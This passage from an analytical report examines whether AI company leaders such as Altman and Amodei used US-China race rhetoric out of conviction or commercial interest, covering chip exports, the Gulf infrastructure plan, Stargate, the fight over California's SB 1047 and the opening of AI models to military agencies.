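The disagreement over chips has continued through two changes in policy. Munis (2026) reports in *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* that speakers brought up China in nearly every session of the Hill and Valley Forum in March 2026. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, asked executives there "to keep American technology American", although Nvidia had recently won approval to sell advanced chips to China. Senator Jim Banks had proposed a bill that would make chip companies serve American customers first. The Office of Senator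 Jim Banks (2026) reported that the bill had broad support in both parties by June, but it had not become law.

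## What did the companies stand to gain in chips, power and capital?

In 2024 OpenAI was spending about $7 billion a year and taking in a little over $3 billion, according to The New York Times' *Behind OpenAI’s audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024). OpenAI wanted to spend far more. Developers had to pay to train a new model before knowing what it would earn, and each generation cost several times as much to train as the last. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training the largest models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or about 33-fold every four years.

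Besides money, a data centre needs land, permits and a connection to the electricity grid. Ghaffary reported in *OpenAI pitched White House on need of massive 5GW data center buildout* that American power projects faced long waits for grid connections, slow permits and labour shortages. The White House's *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (2025) acknowledged that environmental reviews and state and local permits could take years. A company that wanted to build abroad might also need a licence to export the chips.

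Foreign money was also difficult to take, because a committee led by the US Treasury can block foreign investments that threaten national security. In November 2023, BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that the United States had made a fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company sell its stake in a chip start-up that Altman had backed.

### Altman's plan for the Gulf

Late in 2023 Altman began pitching a plan to build chip factories and data centres around the world. He took it to chipmakers in Asia, officials in Washington and investors in the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies with spare electricity and very large state investment funds. Under the original plan, the Emirates would pay for several chip plants, which can cost up to $43 billion each. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could then make Nvidia's chips more cheaply and in larger numbers, and OpenAI and other companies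 would put them in new data centres, some of them in the Emirates.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2024 that Sam Altman's chip project might require $5 trillion to $7 trillion. The newspaper put global chip sales in 2023 at $527 billion, in an extract quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars To Reshape Business of Chips*. According to the *New York Times*, Altman had told TSMC's executives that $7 trillion would pay for 36 chip plants and additional data centres. Even at $43 billion each, the plants would have cost only about $1.5 trillion, so most of the money must have been for something other than the plants. The executives thought the idea absurd and began calling him a "podcasting bro". OpenAI later denied ever considering projects costing trillions and said it was exploring projects costing hundreds of billions.

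More seriously, American officials objected that China might get the technology through the Emirates. They were especially worried about G42, an Emirati AI company already partnered with OpenAI. Fortune (2023) reported that the Biden administration had flagged G42 as a security risk because of its Chinese connections, and that the company had promised to stop using Chinese hardware. "We cannot work with both sides", its chief executive said. CSIS's *Silicon Valley Should Carefully Assess Its AI and Semiconductor Dealings* urged American companies to pursue their bolder chip plans in the United States and friendly countries instead.

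Altman told some potential investors that he could not go ahead without Washington's approval, according to a Bloomberg report republished by TechCentral on 16 February. Besides antitrust law, the report said, the two main obstacles were a possible national security review of Emirati investment and a rule, in force since October 2023, that companies needed a licence to send certain advanced chips to much of the Middle East. Altman met the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and by the spring he was on a text-message thread with her, as The Washington Post reported. By then he had made at least four fundraising trips to the Emirates for a proposed company that his colleagues called "InfraCo".

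Washington still wanted American companies to do business in the Emirates, because officials hoped they would displace Chinese companies in the region. The Post also revealed that in June 2023 the White House had invited executives from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to meet the Emirati national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. Officials told the Emiratis that they would have to choose a side if they wanted the best American technology.

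Over the following months, the plan became smaller and its focus shifted to the United States. In Tokyo that spring, a Japanese official laughed when OpenAI said it was looking for 5 gigawatts of electricity, about a thousand times what an average data centre uses. OpenAI also discussed a site in the North Sea with German officials. By early September, Altman planned to begin in American states at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Infrastructure Plan Aims to Spend Tens of Billions in US* (2024). The New York Times attributed the shift to the United States to "political pressures".

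### Did the talk of democracy follow the objections?

On 13 February 2024, days after the *Journal*'s report, Altman told a summit in Dubai by video that the Emirates could be the world's "regulatory sandbox" for AI, according to *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a 'regulatory sandbox' for AI* (Newman, 2024). He also thought the country was well placed to lead discussions about a unified global policy on advanced AI. In May he called for a US-led coalition, and in July he told *Washington Post* readers that there were only two options, democratic or authoritarian. The Emirates have no political parties and no elected government, so someone who divided the world that way would not normally pick them to lead talks on global AI rules.

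The requests in the July op-ed also fit the difficulties that Altman had met since the winter.

| Request in the op-ed | Business need it served |
|---|---|
| Better protection for model weights and training data | Guarding OpenAI's most valuable property, and reassuring officials who had told companies to protect their technology in the Gulf |
| Many more data centres and power plants | Computing power to train and run larger models |
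| Clarity about export controls | Knowing whether OpenAI and its partners could get licences for chips in the Gulf |
| Clarity about foreign investment rules | Knowing whether they could accept Emirati money |
| Rules on which chips, data and code foreign data centres may hold | Knowing which overseas sites would be legal |
| New bodies for global governance | None that was obvious |

The requests about export controls and foreign investment are the most revealing because they concern the two obstacles Bloomberg reported in February. It is unusual to bring up foreign investment rules in a newspaper article about dictatorship unless the writer is trying to raise money abroad. The security request also concerned the companies' own property. GZERO Media quoted the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who found it ironic that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from companies like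 OpenAI but not about OpenAI taking it from the people who created it.

Altman had good reason to talk about China, because officials feared that his project would help it. At the White House in September, he defended working with the Emirates, the part of his plan that officials trusted least, by warning that the United States risked falling behind China and that China would work with the Emirates if the United States did not.

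But the same sequence could have occurred if the officials had persuaded Altman. He spent months talking to people who knew a good deal about Chinese activity in the Gulf, and he may have come away more worried. He had also reportedly warned intelligence officials about China in 2017, long before he had a Gulf plan to defend. So the objections are a good explanation of why he emphasised democracy and American leadership in mid-2024, but they don't show that he disbelieved what he was saying.

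### From the op-ed to Stargate

Altman wrote in the op-ed that infrastructure "is destiny", and on 12 September 2024 he presented a study called "Infrastructure Is Destiny" at the White House. It proposed data centres costing $100 billion each, about 20 times as much as the most powerful ones at the time. Each would hold two million AI chips and use 5 gigawatts of electricity. He said they would help reindustrialise America and create as many as 500,000 jobs.

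Joe Dominguez, the head of the power company Constellation Energy, told Bloomberg (2024) he had heard Altman was talking about five to seven such sites. Together they would have needed 25 to 35 gigawatts, or between a quarter and a little over a third of what all American nuclear plants can generate. Dominguez did not think this was feasible, and certainly not soon enough to help with national security. Since his company sells electricity, he had no obvious reason to discourage a huge customer. If he was right about the timing, the largest version of the plan would have helped OpenAI's business in the 2030s more than it helped win a race that Altman considered urgent.

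Other companies besides OpenAI also asked for help. The White House (2024) listed Amodei, Jensen Huang, Brad Smith and senior executives of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta among those at the meeting. After the meeting, the administration set up a task force on data centres and promised more help with permits. The Department of Energy formed a team to steer developers towards its loans, grants and tax credits. The White House justified these measures as a way to maintain American leadership in AI. Public-interest organisations objected, in a letter published by the consumer law group NCLC (2024), that the White House had announced its priorities after hearing from technology and energy executives.

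That autumn OpenAI reused the op-ed's language in documents about infrastructure. In an October paper on the economics of data centres, OpenAI (2024) repeated the op-ed's headline, calling "who will control the future of AI" the urgent question of the time. In a blueprint published on 13 November, OpenAI (2024) asked for special zones with faster permits and a law to expand power lines. The company also asked the government to commit to buying energy from new projects, which would reduce the risk for private investors.

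The November blueprint estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects, and that it would go either to projects backed by the United States or to those backed by China. It quoted Altman's line that "there is no third option", which he had used in July about a choice between two kinds of political order, and applied it to where investors would put their money. OpenAI also proposed building data centres with the Emirates and their neighbours, as part of an economic bloc large enough to compete with China's. It was now sorting countries by whether they sided with Washington, as American foreign policy has often done, so a friendly monarchy could be on the democratic side.

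On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Altman joined him at the White House to announce the Stargate Project (Nolan, 2025, *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?*). Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle stood with them. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) promised an investment of $500 billion in American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately, and said that this would "secure American leadership in AI". The money was to come from private and foreign investors. Trump offered to speed up the supply of electricity through emergency declarations.

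One of Stargate's four initial funders was MGX, the Emirati investment company with which OpenAI had discussed the original plan. Altman had kept the Gulf money but moved the data centres to Texas, which addressed much of what officials had disliked. The Stargate name predated his op-ed, as the technology publication The Information reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were considering a $100 billion supercomputer with that name.

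### Do the companies' interests predict their positions?

Nvidia's opposition to export controls is the easiest position to predict, because the company earned about $17 billion from China in the year to January 2025, roughly 13% of its revenue, and every tightening of the controls put more of that at risk. Nvidia argued that America would lead if the rest of the world built its AI on American chips.

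Amodei's support for the controls fits Anthropic's interests, because the controls hold back Chinese competitors and, in a shortage, leave more chips for American buyers. OpenAI stood to gain in the same ways, but Altman asked only for clearer rules. His plan for an OpenAI project in the Gulf probably explains the difference, because strict controls on chips for the Middle East would have obstructed it. Anthropic had no comparable project there.

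Microsoft also had business in the Gulf. It announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. That December, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the U.S. government had cleared advanced chips for export to the Emirates under the deal. The following month, Brad Smith published his essay asking for quick exports to friendly countries.

In his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg presented giving AI models away as an American advantage. It was also the policy that cost his own company least. Meta earns its money from advertising and, as he pointed out, selling access to AI models was not its business, so it lost much less by giving them away than OpenAI or Anthropic would have. It could also benefit when outside developers improved its models.

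Each company's requests closely followed its business, but commercial interest predicts much less well which leaders took up race rhetoric. Musk's xAI needed chips, electricity and outside capital at least as badly as OpenAI did, and it took money from a Saudi investor, Kingdom Holding, in May 2024. Yet Musk did not make beating China a theme that year. Google also wanted permits and power for its data centres but did not adopt race rhetoric until February 2025. It could pay for much of its construction out of profits, which may have made Washington's help less urgent, but that explanation does not apply to xAI.

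Anthropic's fundraising is another partial exception. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had ruled out Saudi money in its last funding round, citing national security. A company that cared only about capital would have had no reason to refuse it. Anthropic probably had little need for the money, however, since Amazon and Google had already promised it billions. An Abu Dhabi state investor did buy Anthropic shares that year, but from the bankrupt exchange FTX, so Anthropic did not receive the money.

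### What would a sincere believer have asked for?

Altman asked for more data centres, more power plants and better protection against spies. A leader who really thought that computing power would decide a contest with China would have wanted the same things. The worry about electricity also had a factual basis. OpenAI calculated in *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, equal to a third of total US capacity. But an opportunist would also have cited that figure and asked for faster permits, so the requests alone don't show whether Altman believed the argument or was just using it.

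Altman wanted a vast expansion of computing power before he publicly justified it as a way for democracies to win. In private he compared data centres to the spread of electricity, which people found better uses for as it became more plentiful. The plan therefore probably did not originate in fear of China, although he could have come to see that as a second good reason for it.

The first version of the plan is harder to reconcile with the op-ed. Someone who mainly feared authoritarian control of AI would be unlikely to begin by asking an autocracy with Chinese connections to pay for chip plants and host data centres. Altman could reply that he sought Washington's permission early, and that the Emirates would otherwise have turned to China. American officials were making much the same argument. But that is a case for working with the Emirates under strict conditions, and the conditions came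 mostly from Washington.

The infrastructure campaign explains much less about Amodei. He attended the September meeting, and Anthropic needed electricity as much as its competitors did, but his main request was for chip controls. He had asked for export limits before Altman began pitching his plan in the Gulf. Tighter controls would have helped Anthropic, but would not have provided it with a data centre or money.

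## Was the race argument used to resist regulation?

Investors, companies and trade groups spent much of 2024 fighting a California bill on AI safety, and some of them said the bill would help China. The fight began before Altman's op-ed and ended shortly before Amodei's essay, so it is a good test of whether company leaders took up race rhetoric to avoid regulation.

### What SB 1047 would have required

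The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually known as SB 1047, was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage to infrastructure. It would have covered only very large models. Until 2027, that meant models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of over $100 million, or versions of those models that someone had spent more than $10 million adapting.

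Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to write a safety plan, publish it with any secrets removed, and be able to shut the model down completely. The plan would have had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms. Nobody could have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one. From 2026, developers would also have needed a yearly outside audit. They would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could have sued them.

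Some of these duties would have made it harder for China to steal American models. Developers would have had to take reasonable precautions against "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled, well-funded attackers who often work for governments, and to report any theft of model weights. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model. People whose main fear was Chinese spying therefore had some reason to like the bill.

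### Who said it would help China?

On 15 July, ten days before Altman's op-ed, Fortune (2024) reported that opponents of the bill claimed it would let China take the lead. They also complained that it was vague and would hurt start-ups and open-source developers.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used the race argument heavily against California's SB 1047. According to Transformer, the firm paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which asked Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In a letter of 2 August to Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was "the worst time" for new burdens. The firm cited as evidence a *New York Times* article published on the same day as Altman's op-ed.

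But the seven objections the firm then listed were about start-ups, criminal penalties, civil liability, California's economy, vague wording, the shutdown rule and open-source models, not China. The firm had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, so it would have had reason to raise all seven even if China had no AI industry. It mentioned China again when it warned that developers might move there or to other states and countries. The warning about China is hard to take seriously, because a developer who moved there would lose legal access to the best American chips.

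Other opponents made more ordinary business complaints. Google said the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta said it would deter innovation, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to "untenable liability risks" and to the bill's shutdown and customer-check rules. In a letter published by the R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, trade associations and think tanks complained that parts of the bill went further than the European Union's AI law. In mid-August, The Nation (2024) found that no major AI company supported the bill and that some were letting trade associations speak for them.

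### Two letters on the same day

OpenAI and Anthropic both set out their positions on 21 August. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed the bill (OpenAI, 2024). He wrote that OpenAI supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely, but that the federal government should regulate AI because of its importance for competitiveness and national security. He named China once, saying that a clear federal framework would help the United States "maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China". In the next sentence he cited Altman's op-ed for the idea of sharing AI with allies and developing countries. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California.

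The case for federal regulation is reasonable, because federal agencies know far more than a state does about weapons and foreign spies, but it counts against a state law only if Congress is likely to act. Kwon pointed to voluntary commitments, Biden's executive order and bills to support testing and research, none of which would have replaced the safety plans and audits that California wanted to require. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was largely right, since Kwon's complaint was about which government should make and enforce the rules. Four weeks earlier, Altman's op-ed had asked for better defences against theft. The bill OpenAI now opposed would have required such defences, and Kwon did not discuss that part of it.

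Anthropic had at first opposed the bill too. In a 23 July letter to the chair of an Assembly committee, Anthropic (2024) said it would support SB 1047 only with substantial changes. It wanted to abolish a proposed state agency and greatly limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Under its proposal, developers would still have had to publish safety plans and would have shared liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. The letter mentioned American competitiveness but not China.

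Legislators accepted many of the changes. In his letter of 21 August to Governor Gavin Newsom, Amodei wrote that the new bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", although Anthropic was "not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He thought companies like his could manage the burden. He agreed with Kwon that national security might in theory be best left to the federal government, but feared that action by Congress "simply will not occur in the necessary window of time". He expected serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years. He did not mention China, though he published his entente strategy less than two months later.

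The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says Anthropic "waffled". That is partly fair, because the company had helped to weaken the bill and then gave it only hedged support. Its support was still modest evidence that the company was sincere, because Amodei was accepting audits and possible liability for his own company while the rest of the industry mostly opposed the bill. But Anthropic had already adopted the kind of safety plan the bill required, so the law would have been less of a burden to it than to a company without one.

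The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that it might give the public "a false sense of security". He did not mention China. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that he disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national-security implications.

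Newsom's stated reasons may not have been his real ones. He began by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and several of the state's Democrats in Congress had told him they feared for its economy. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, called Andreessen Horowitz's campaign a "winning crusade". The firm may well have helped to defeat the bill, but it is doubtful that the warning about China had much effect.

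### What OpenAI asked for in March 2025

OpenAI relied much more on arguments about China after Trump took office. On 13 March 2025, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, sent the White House the company's proposals for an AI Action Plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found that every proposal invoked it. The table lists the main proposals in Lehane (2025), except the request for help with infrastructure.

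| Subject | What OpenAI wanted | How China came in |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Federal protection from state rules on frontier models | State laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones |
| Copyright | Freedom to train models on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will probably ignore copyright and already have the data |
| Government purchasing | Faster adoption of AI by federal agencies | China has ambitious targets for official and military use |
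| Export controls | Fewer limits on sales to most countries, none to China | American AI must win the world's users before Chinese AI does |

The proposal on state laws was a big change from Kwon's August 2024 letter, which said that OpenAI wanted federal regulation instead of state regulation. Seven months later, Lehane proposed a federal partnership that companies could join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Those that joined would get protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such rules was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed nearly six months earlier. Lehane acknowledged that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress.

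Some of Lehane's worries were reasonable. Hundreds of conflicting state laws could be a real burden, and an American company might build worse models if it had less training data than its Chinese rivals. But the same reasoning would count against any law that costs American companies money and that Chinese companies can ignore, including a minimum wage. To justify scrapping a particular rule, he needed to show that it would slow American AI and that the delay would do more harm than the rule prevented.

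Lehane also used the word "democratic" more broadly than Altman had in July 2024. The first principle on his list for democratic AI was a free market. He wanted to protect people's freedom to use AGI from autocratic powers and also from "layers of laws and bureaucracy", so he treated American regulation, like autocracy, as a threat to that freedom.

The White House had invited some of these arguments, because Trump had ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. Other companies that responded to the White House's request did not all draw the same conclusions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that Google was less explicit about China but also asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

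Anthropic also promised to help strengthen American "dominance", but its requests would have given the government a larger role. In its submission of 6 March, Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute and build up the government's capacity to test powerful models. It said that if evidence showed critical risks to national security, developers "should be required" to test for them. It wanted to ban sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip that export controls did not then cover. It also proposed new government security standards for AI data centres, and rewards in federal contracts for companies that protected their models better.

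Anthropic also had commercial requests. It wanted federal agencies to use AI wherever their employees worked with text, images, audio or video, which would have created a large market for its products. But it kept using the race to argue for rules. That summer, its response to the finished plan, *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan*, called strict export controls and transparency standards for AI developers "crucial next steps for securing American AI leadership".

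Meta made the argument to the public through the American Edge Project, an advocacy group it funds. Transformer reports that the group ran advertisements in 2025 about the AI race with China. The group's chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had given senators a similar warning in 2018, when the subject was Facebook.

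### From licences to "sensible regulation"

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing that its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, had titled "Winning the AI Race". When he announced it, Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Two years earlier, he had asked senators for an agency that could license powerful models, which by design would slow companies down by making them wait for permission.

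The AI Now Institute dates Altman's reversal earlier, contrasting his 2023 testimony that regulation was "essential" with OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 fifteen months later. But a person can want a federal licensing agency and still oppose a state law. His support for a licensing agency is much harder to reconcile with the voluntary scheme of March 2025. Altman may have decided that licensing was a bad idea, but he could also see that senators who had welcomed it in 2023 were now competing to sound tough on China.

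Two weeks after the hearing, the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a larger bill. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the race to China. The ban did not become law.

The industry then put money into elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, or political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Transformer reports that it raised over $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs, one for AI policy in California and the other for state candidates who shared its views. Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, had joined the investors who made the loudest claims about China in 2024, though OpenAI's own letter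 against SB 1047 had mentioned China only once.

### Does removing safeguards make a country safer?

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that deregulating AI to stay ahead of rivals makes a country less secure. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up oversight of AI to keep its lead. He says this makes sense only if a lead gained by deregulating will last, regulation slows companies down substantially, and the extra speed improves security by more than the lost safeguards would have.

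Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Like the test scores from 2024, this figure probably overstates how far China had caught up. His stronger argument is that AI knowledge spreads quickly, so a country cannot keep for long any advantage it gains by cutting safety.

Abiri relies partly on research about environmental rules, some of which pushed companies to invent cleaner technology, but cars and chemical plants are only distantly comparable to AI. Amodei's letter on SB 1047 is more direct evidence, since he ran a company that would have had to comply and judged the burden feasible. His judgment applies only to that bill, however, and a badly written law could still do a lot of damage.

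His third point is the most persuasive. A terrorist who uses an American model to make a biological weapon threatens Americans whichever country leads in AI, and so does a model that its developers cannot control. Weak security at an American company can also hand its lead to China. If both countries remove safeguards for fear of each other, each becomes more dangerous to itself and to the other, which is what Abiri means by his title. He finds a milder version of the same thinking in Beijing, which in 2023 dropped a plan to license all generative AI services. But China kept security assessments and required companies to register their algorithms, so the Americans who warned about regulation were competing with an industry that was also regulated.

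Abiri is less reliable about Anthropic. He quotes its request that the government eliminate "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment" as evidence that it wanted deregulation, but he leaves out the next words, "at the federal agencies". Anthropic was asking the government to make it easier for federal agencies to use AI, and a few pages earlier Anthropic had raised the possibility of compulsory testing.

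Others who feared China, including Aschenbrenner, also wanted more control over AI companies, so belief in the race does not automatically lead to deregulation. Someone who thinks Chinese spies are about to steal the most important technology in history should want compulsory security. OpenAI's 2025 proposals are odd by that reasoning. Lehane suggested strict security requirements for data centres in allied countries, including controls on staff and model weights, but proposed a voluntary partnership for companies in the United States.

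### Cause or opportunity?

Andreessen Horowitz probably talked about China mainly because it opposed regulation. Marc Andreessen used the race argument to oppose AI safety rules in 2023, and his firm used it again when California proposed some.

The evidence suggests that Altman did not start making the race argument in 2024 to resist regulation. None of the four requests in his op-ed was about state laws, which he would probably have mentioned if his main aim had been to stop California's SB 1047. He had already called for a US-led coalition in May 2024, and OpenAI did not publicly oppose the bill until August. He also did not need China as a reason to resist rules. In May 2023, the month he asked senators for licensing, Reuters reported his warning that OpenAI might leave the European Union if its regulations were too strict. He may have hoped that talk of a race would make legislators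 more cautious about regulating, but nothing on record shows that this was why he began making the argument.

By March 2025 OpenAI was clearly exploiting the race argument to resist regulation. Its mentions of China rose from one to more than 30 partly because the later document was longer and was written for the Trump administration rather than a Democratic state senator. But those differences don't explain why OpenAI had stopped asking for binding federal rules in place of state ones.

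Resistance to regulation explains Amodei's use of the race argument less well than it explains other leaders' use of it. In the summer before he published the entente strategy, he gave qualified support to a law that would bind his own company, and did not use China to argue for or against it.

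## Why did AI companies open their models to defence and intelligence agencies?

In January 2024, six months before Altman's op-ed, OpenAI stopped banning "military and warfare" uses of its models. By the end of the year it was working with a weapons maker, and Anthropic and Meta had also opened their models to American defence and intelligence agencies. In February 2025, Google dropped a promise not to build weapons. Either a belief that democracies must win or the size of the Pentagon's budget could explain these decisions.

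| Date | Step | Newly allowed | Still forbidden | Appeal to democratic leadership? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI rewrites its usage policies | Military work that involves no weapons or injury | Harming people, developing or using weapons | No |
| 13 June 2024 | Retired general Paul Nakasone joins OpenAI's board | No change | No change | No |
| 26 June 2024 | Anthropic makes exceptions for selected agencies | Lawful analysis of foreign intelligence | Weapons, disinformation, censorship, malicious hacking | Only a mention of "elected governments" |
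| 24 October 2024 | OpenAI publishes a national security statement | No change, but a formal review of each project | Harming people, destroying property, developing weapons | Yes |
| 4 November 2024 | Meta opens Llama to American security agencies | Defence and intelligence uses by agencies and their contractors | The same uses by most other people | Yes, naming China |
| 7 November 2024 | Anthropic joins Palantir and Amazon | Claude on systems holding secret data | The uses Anthropic had ruled out in June | No |
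| 4 December 2024 | OpenAI joins Anduril | Help in defending troops against drones | Harming people, developing weapons | Yes, naming China |
| 4 February 2025 | Google revises its AI principles | Weapons and surveillance, no longer ruled out by name | Breaches of widely accepted international law and human rights | Yes |

### OpenAI changed its rules first and its reasons later

OpenAI's old policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), the new policy banned using the service to "harm yourself or others" and kept only weapons as an example. OpenAI did not mention China or democracy when it explained the change. It said it wanted a clearer document with easy-to-remember principles. It also wanted to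 pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The company told Army Technology that the old ban on "military" uses had made it unclear whether such work was allowed.

OpenAI could have allowed the DARPA project with a narrow exception for cybersecurity, so the project does not explain why the company removed the whole ban. Lucy Suchman, who has studied AI since the 1970s, told The Intercept that the new wording allowed OpenAI to support military operations as long as it had no direct part in developing weapons. She thought it disingenuous to treat a weapon as separate from the command systems around it. The old ban may not have restrained OpenAI much, because in 2023 the company refused to say whether it would enforce it.

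OpenAI's models reached the security agencies partly through Microsoft, its largest investor and a major defence contractor. Fortune (2024) reported that in May Microsoft had put GPT-4 on its cloud service for top-secret government work. In August Microsoft agreed to offer OpenAI's models to military and intelligence agencies alongside Palantir's software, including its targeting tools. OpenAI was also looking for defence customers itself. *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) described the company's partnership with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy technology quickly.

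In June OpenAI gave a board seat to Nakasone, who had led the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command until earlier that year. The company stressed his knowledge of cybersecurity and put him on the board's safety and security committee. Altman's stated fear of foreign theft would explain the appointment at least as well as a wish for defence contracts, and Nakasone would have been useful for both.

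OpenAI had changed its policy, and Microsoft had made GPT-4 available for secret work, before Altman wrote in a newspaper that there was "no third option". OpenAI did not connect its defence work to that argument until 24 October, the day Biden issued his security memorandum. In a statement on its approach to national security, OpenAI (2024) wrote that "democracies should continue to take the lead in AI development" and that AI could help countries with democratic values protect people and deter adversaries.

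The first example OpenAI gave was its work with DARPA. In January it had justified the project by the need for a clearer policy, but nine months later it presented the work as part of "democratic AI leadership". This is good evidence that OpenAI used the argument to explain the business afterwards. It doesn't show that Altman invented the argument for that purpose, because he had reportedly warned intelligence officials about China as early as 2017. But OpenAI did not need to make the argument publicly to start working with the Pentagon.

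By December the race was prominent in OpenAI's announcements. The company had partnered with Anduril, which makes drones, missiles and air-defence systems. Their joint press release, reprinted by ASDNews as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), described an "accelerating race between the United States and China" and warned of adversaries who did not share America's "commitment to freedom and democracy". Altman was milder in the release, saying that OpenAI supported American-led efforts to make sure AI "upholds democratic values" and that the partnership would protect American troops.

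The two companies planned to train models on Anduril's data about drone attacks, so that soldiers could notice and assess threats faster and respond to them. This plan is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's October statement that its policies forbade anyone to use its technology to destroy property, because defending against a drone often involves shooting it down. OpenAI could reply that a person or another system would do the shooting, but Suchman had objected to that distinction in January.

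### Anthropic said little about the race when it sold to the military

Anthropic's June exceptions were more specific than OpenAI's new policy. Anthropic wrote that "carefully selected government agencies" could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activities, which would open "a window for diplomacy". The exceptions covered only models at the second level of Anthropic's safety scale, below the level at which it expected a substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse.

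The November partnership went further, with Palantir offering Claude to defence and intelligence agencies on a system the Pentagon had approved for information classified up to "secret". Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that companies that had already mastered the government's complicated contracting rules had an advantage, which helps explain why Anthropic went through Palantir. The announcement sounded more military than Anthropic had in June. In Business Wire's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, promised agencies "decision advantage" in their most critical missions.

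Anthropic's comment came from its head of sales, who talked about analysing data and making departments more efficient. She did not mention China or democracy, although Amodei had published his entente strategy a month before. If Anthropic had adopted race rhetoric to excuse its defence business, the comment would have been an obvious place to use it.

The partnership was consistent with Amodei's writing, since he wanted democracies to have "robust military superiority" and so had little reason to object in principle to supplying the American military. But a leader with no interest in the race might have signed the same deal, because Anthropic gained a new group of customers and its main investor, Amazon, provided the cloud service. The deal is therefore much weaker evidence that Amodei believed his argument than that he acted consistently with it.

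Biden's memorandum, which encouraged security agencies to adopt AI, is a better explanation than Trump's victory for why so many announcements came that autumn. The companies announced their agreement to offer Claude on Palantir's system two days after the election, but it did not depend on the result. Claude had become available there earlier that month, and the agreement must have taken longer than two days to negotiate.

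### Meta and the Chinese army's Llama

Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 banned uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Because anyone could download the model, Meta had few ways to enforce the ban. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama for military purposes (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*).

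In a paper published that June, six researchers, some from the army's leading research academy, described ChatBIT, a tool they had built on an early version of Llama to process intelligence and answer questions relevant to military operations. They hoped it would later help with strategic planning and command decisions. In another paper, two researchers at a state-owned aircraft maker described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics.

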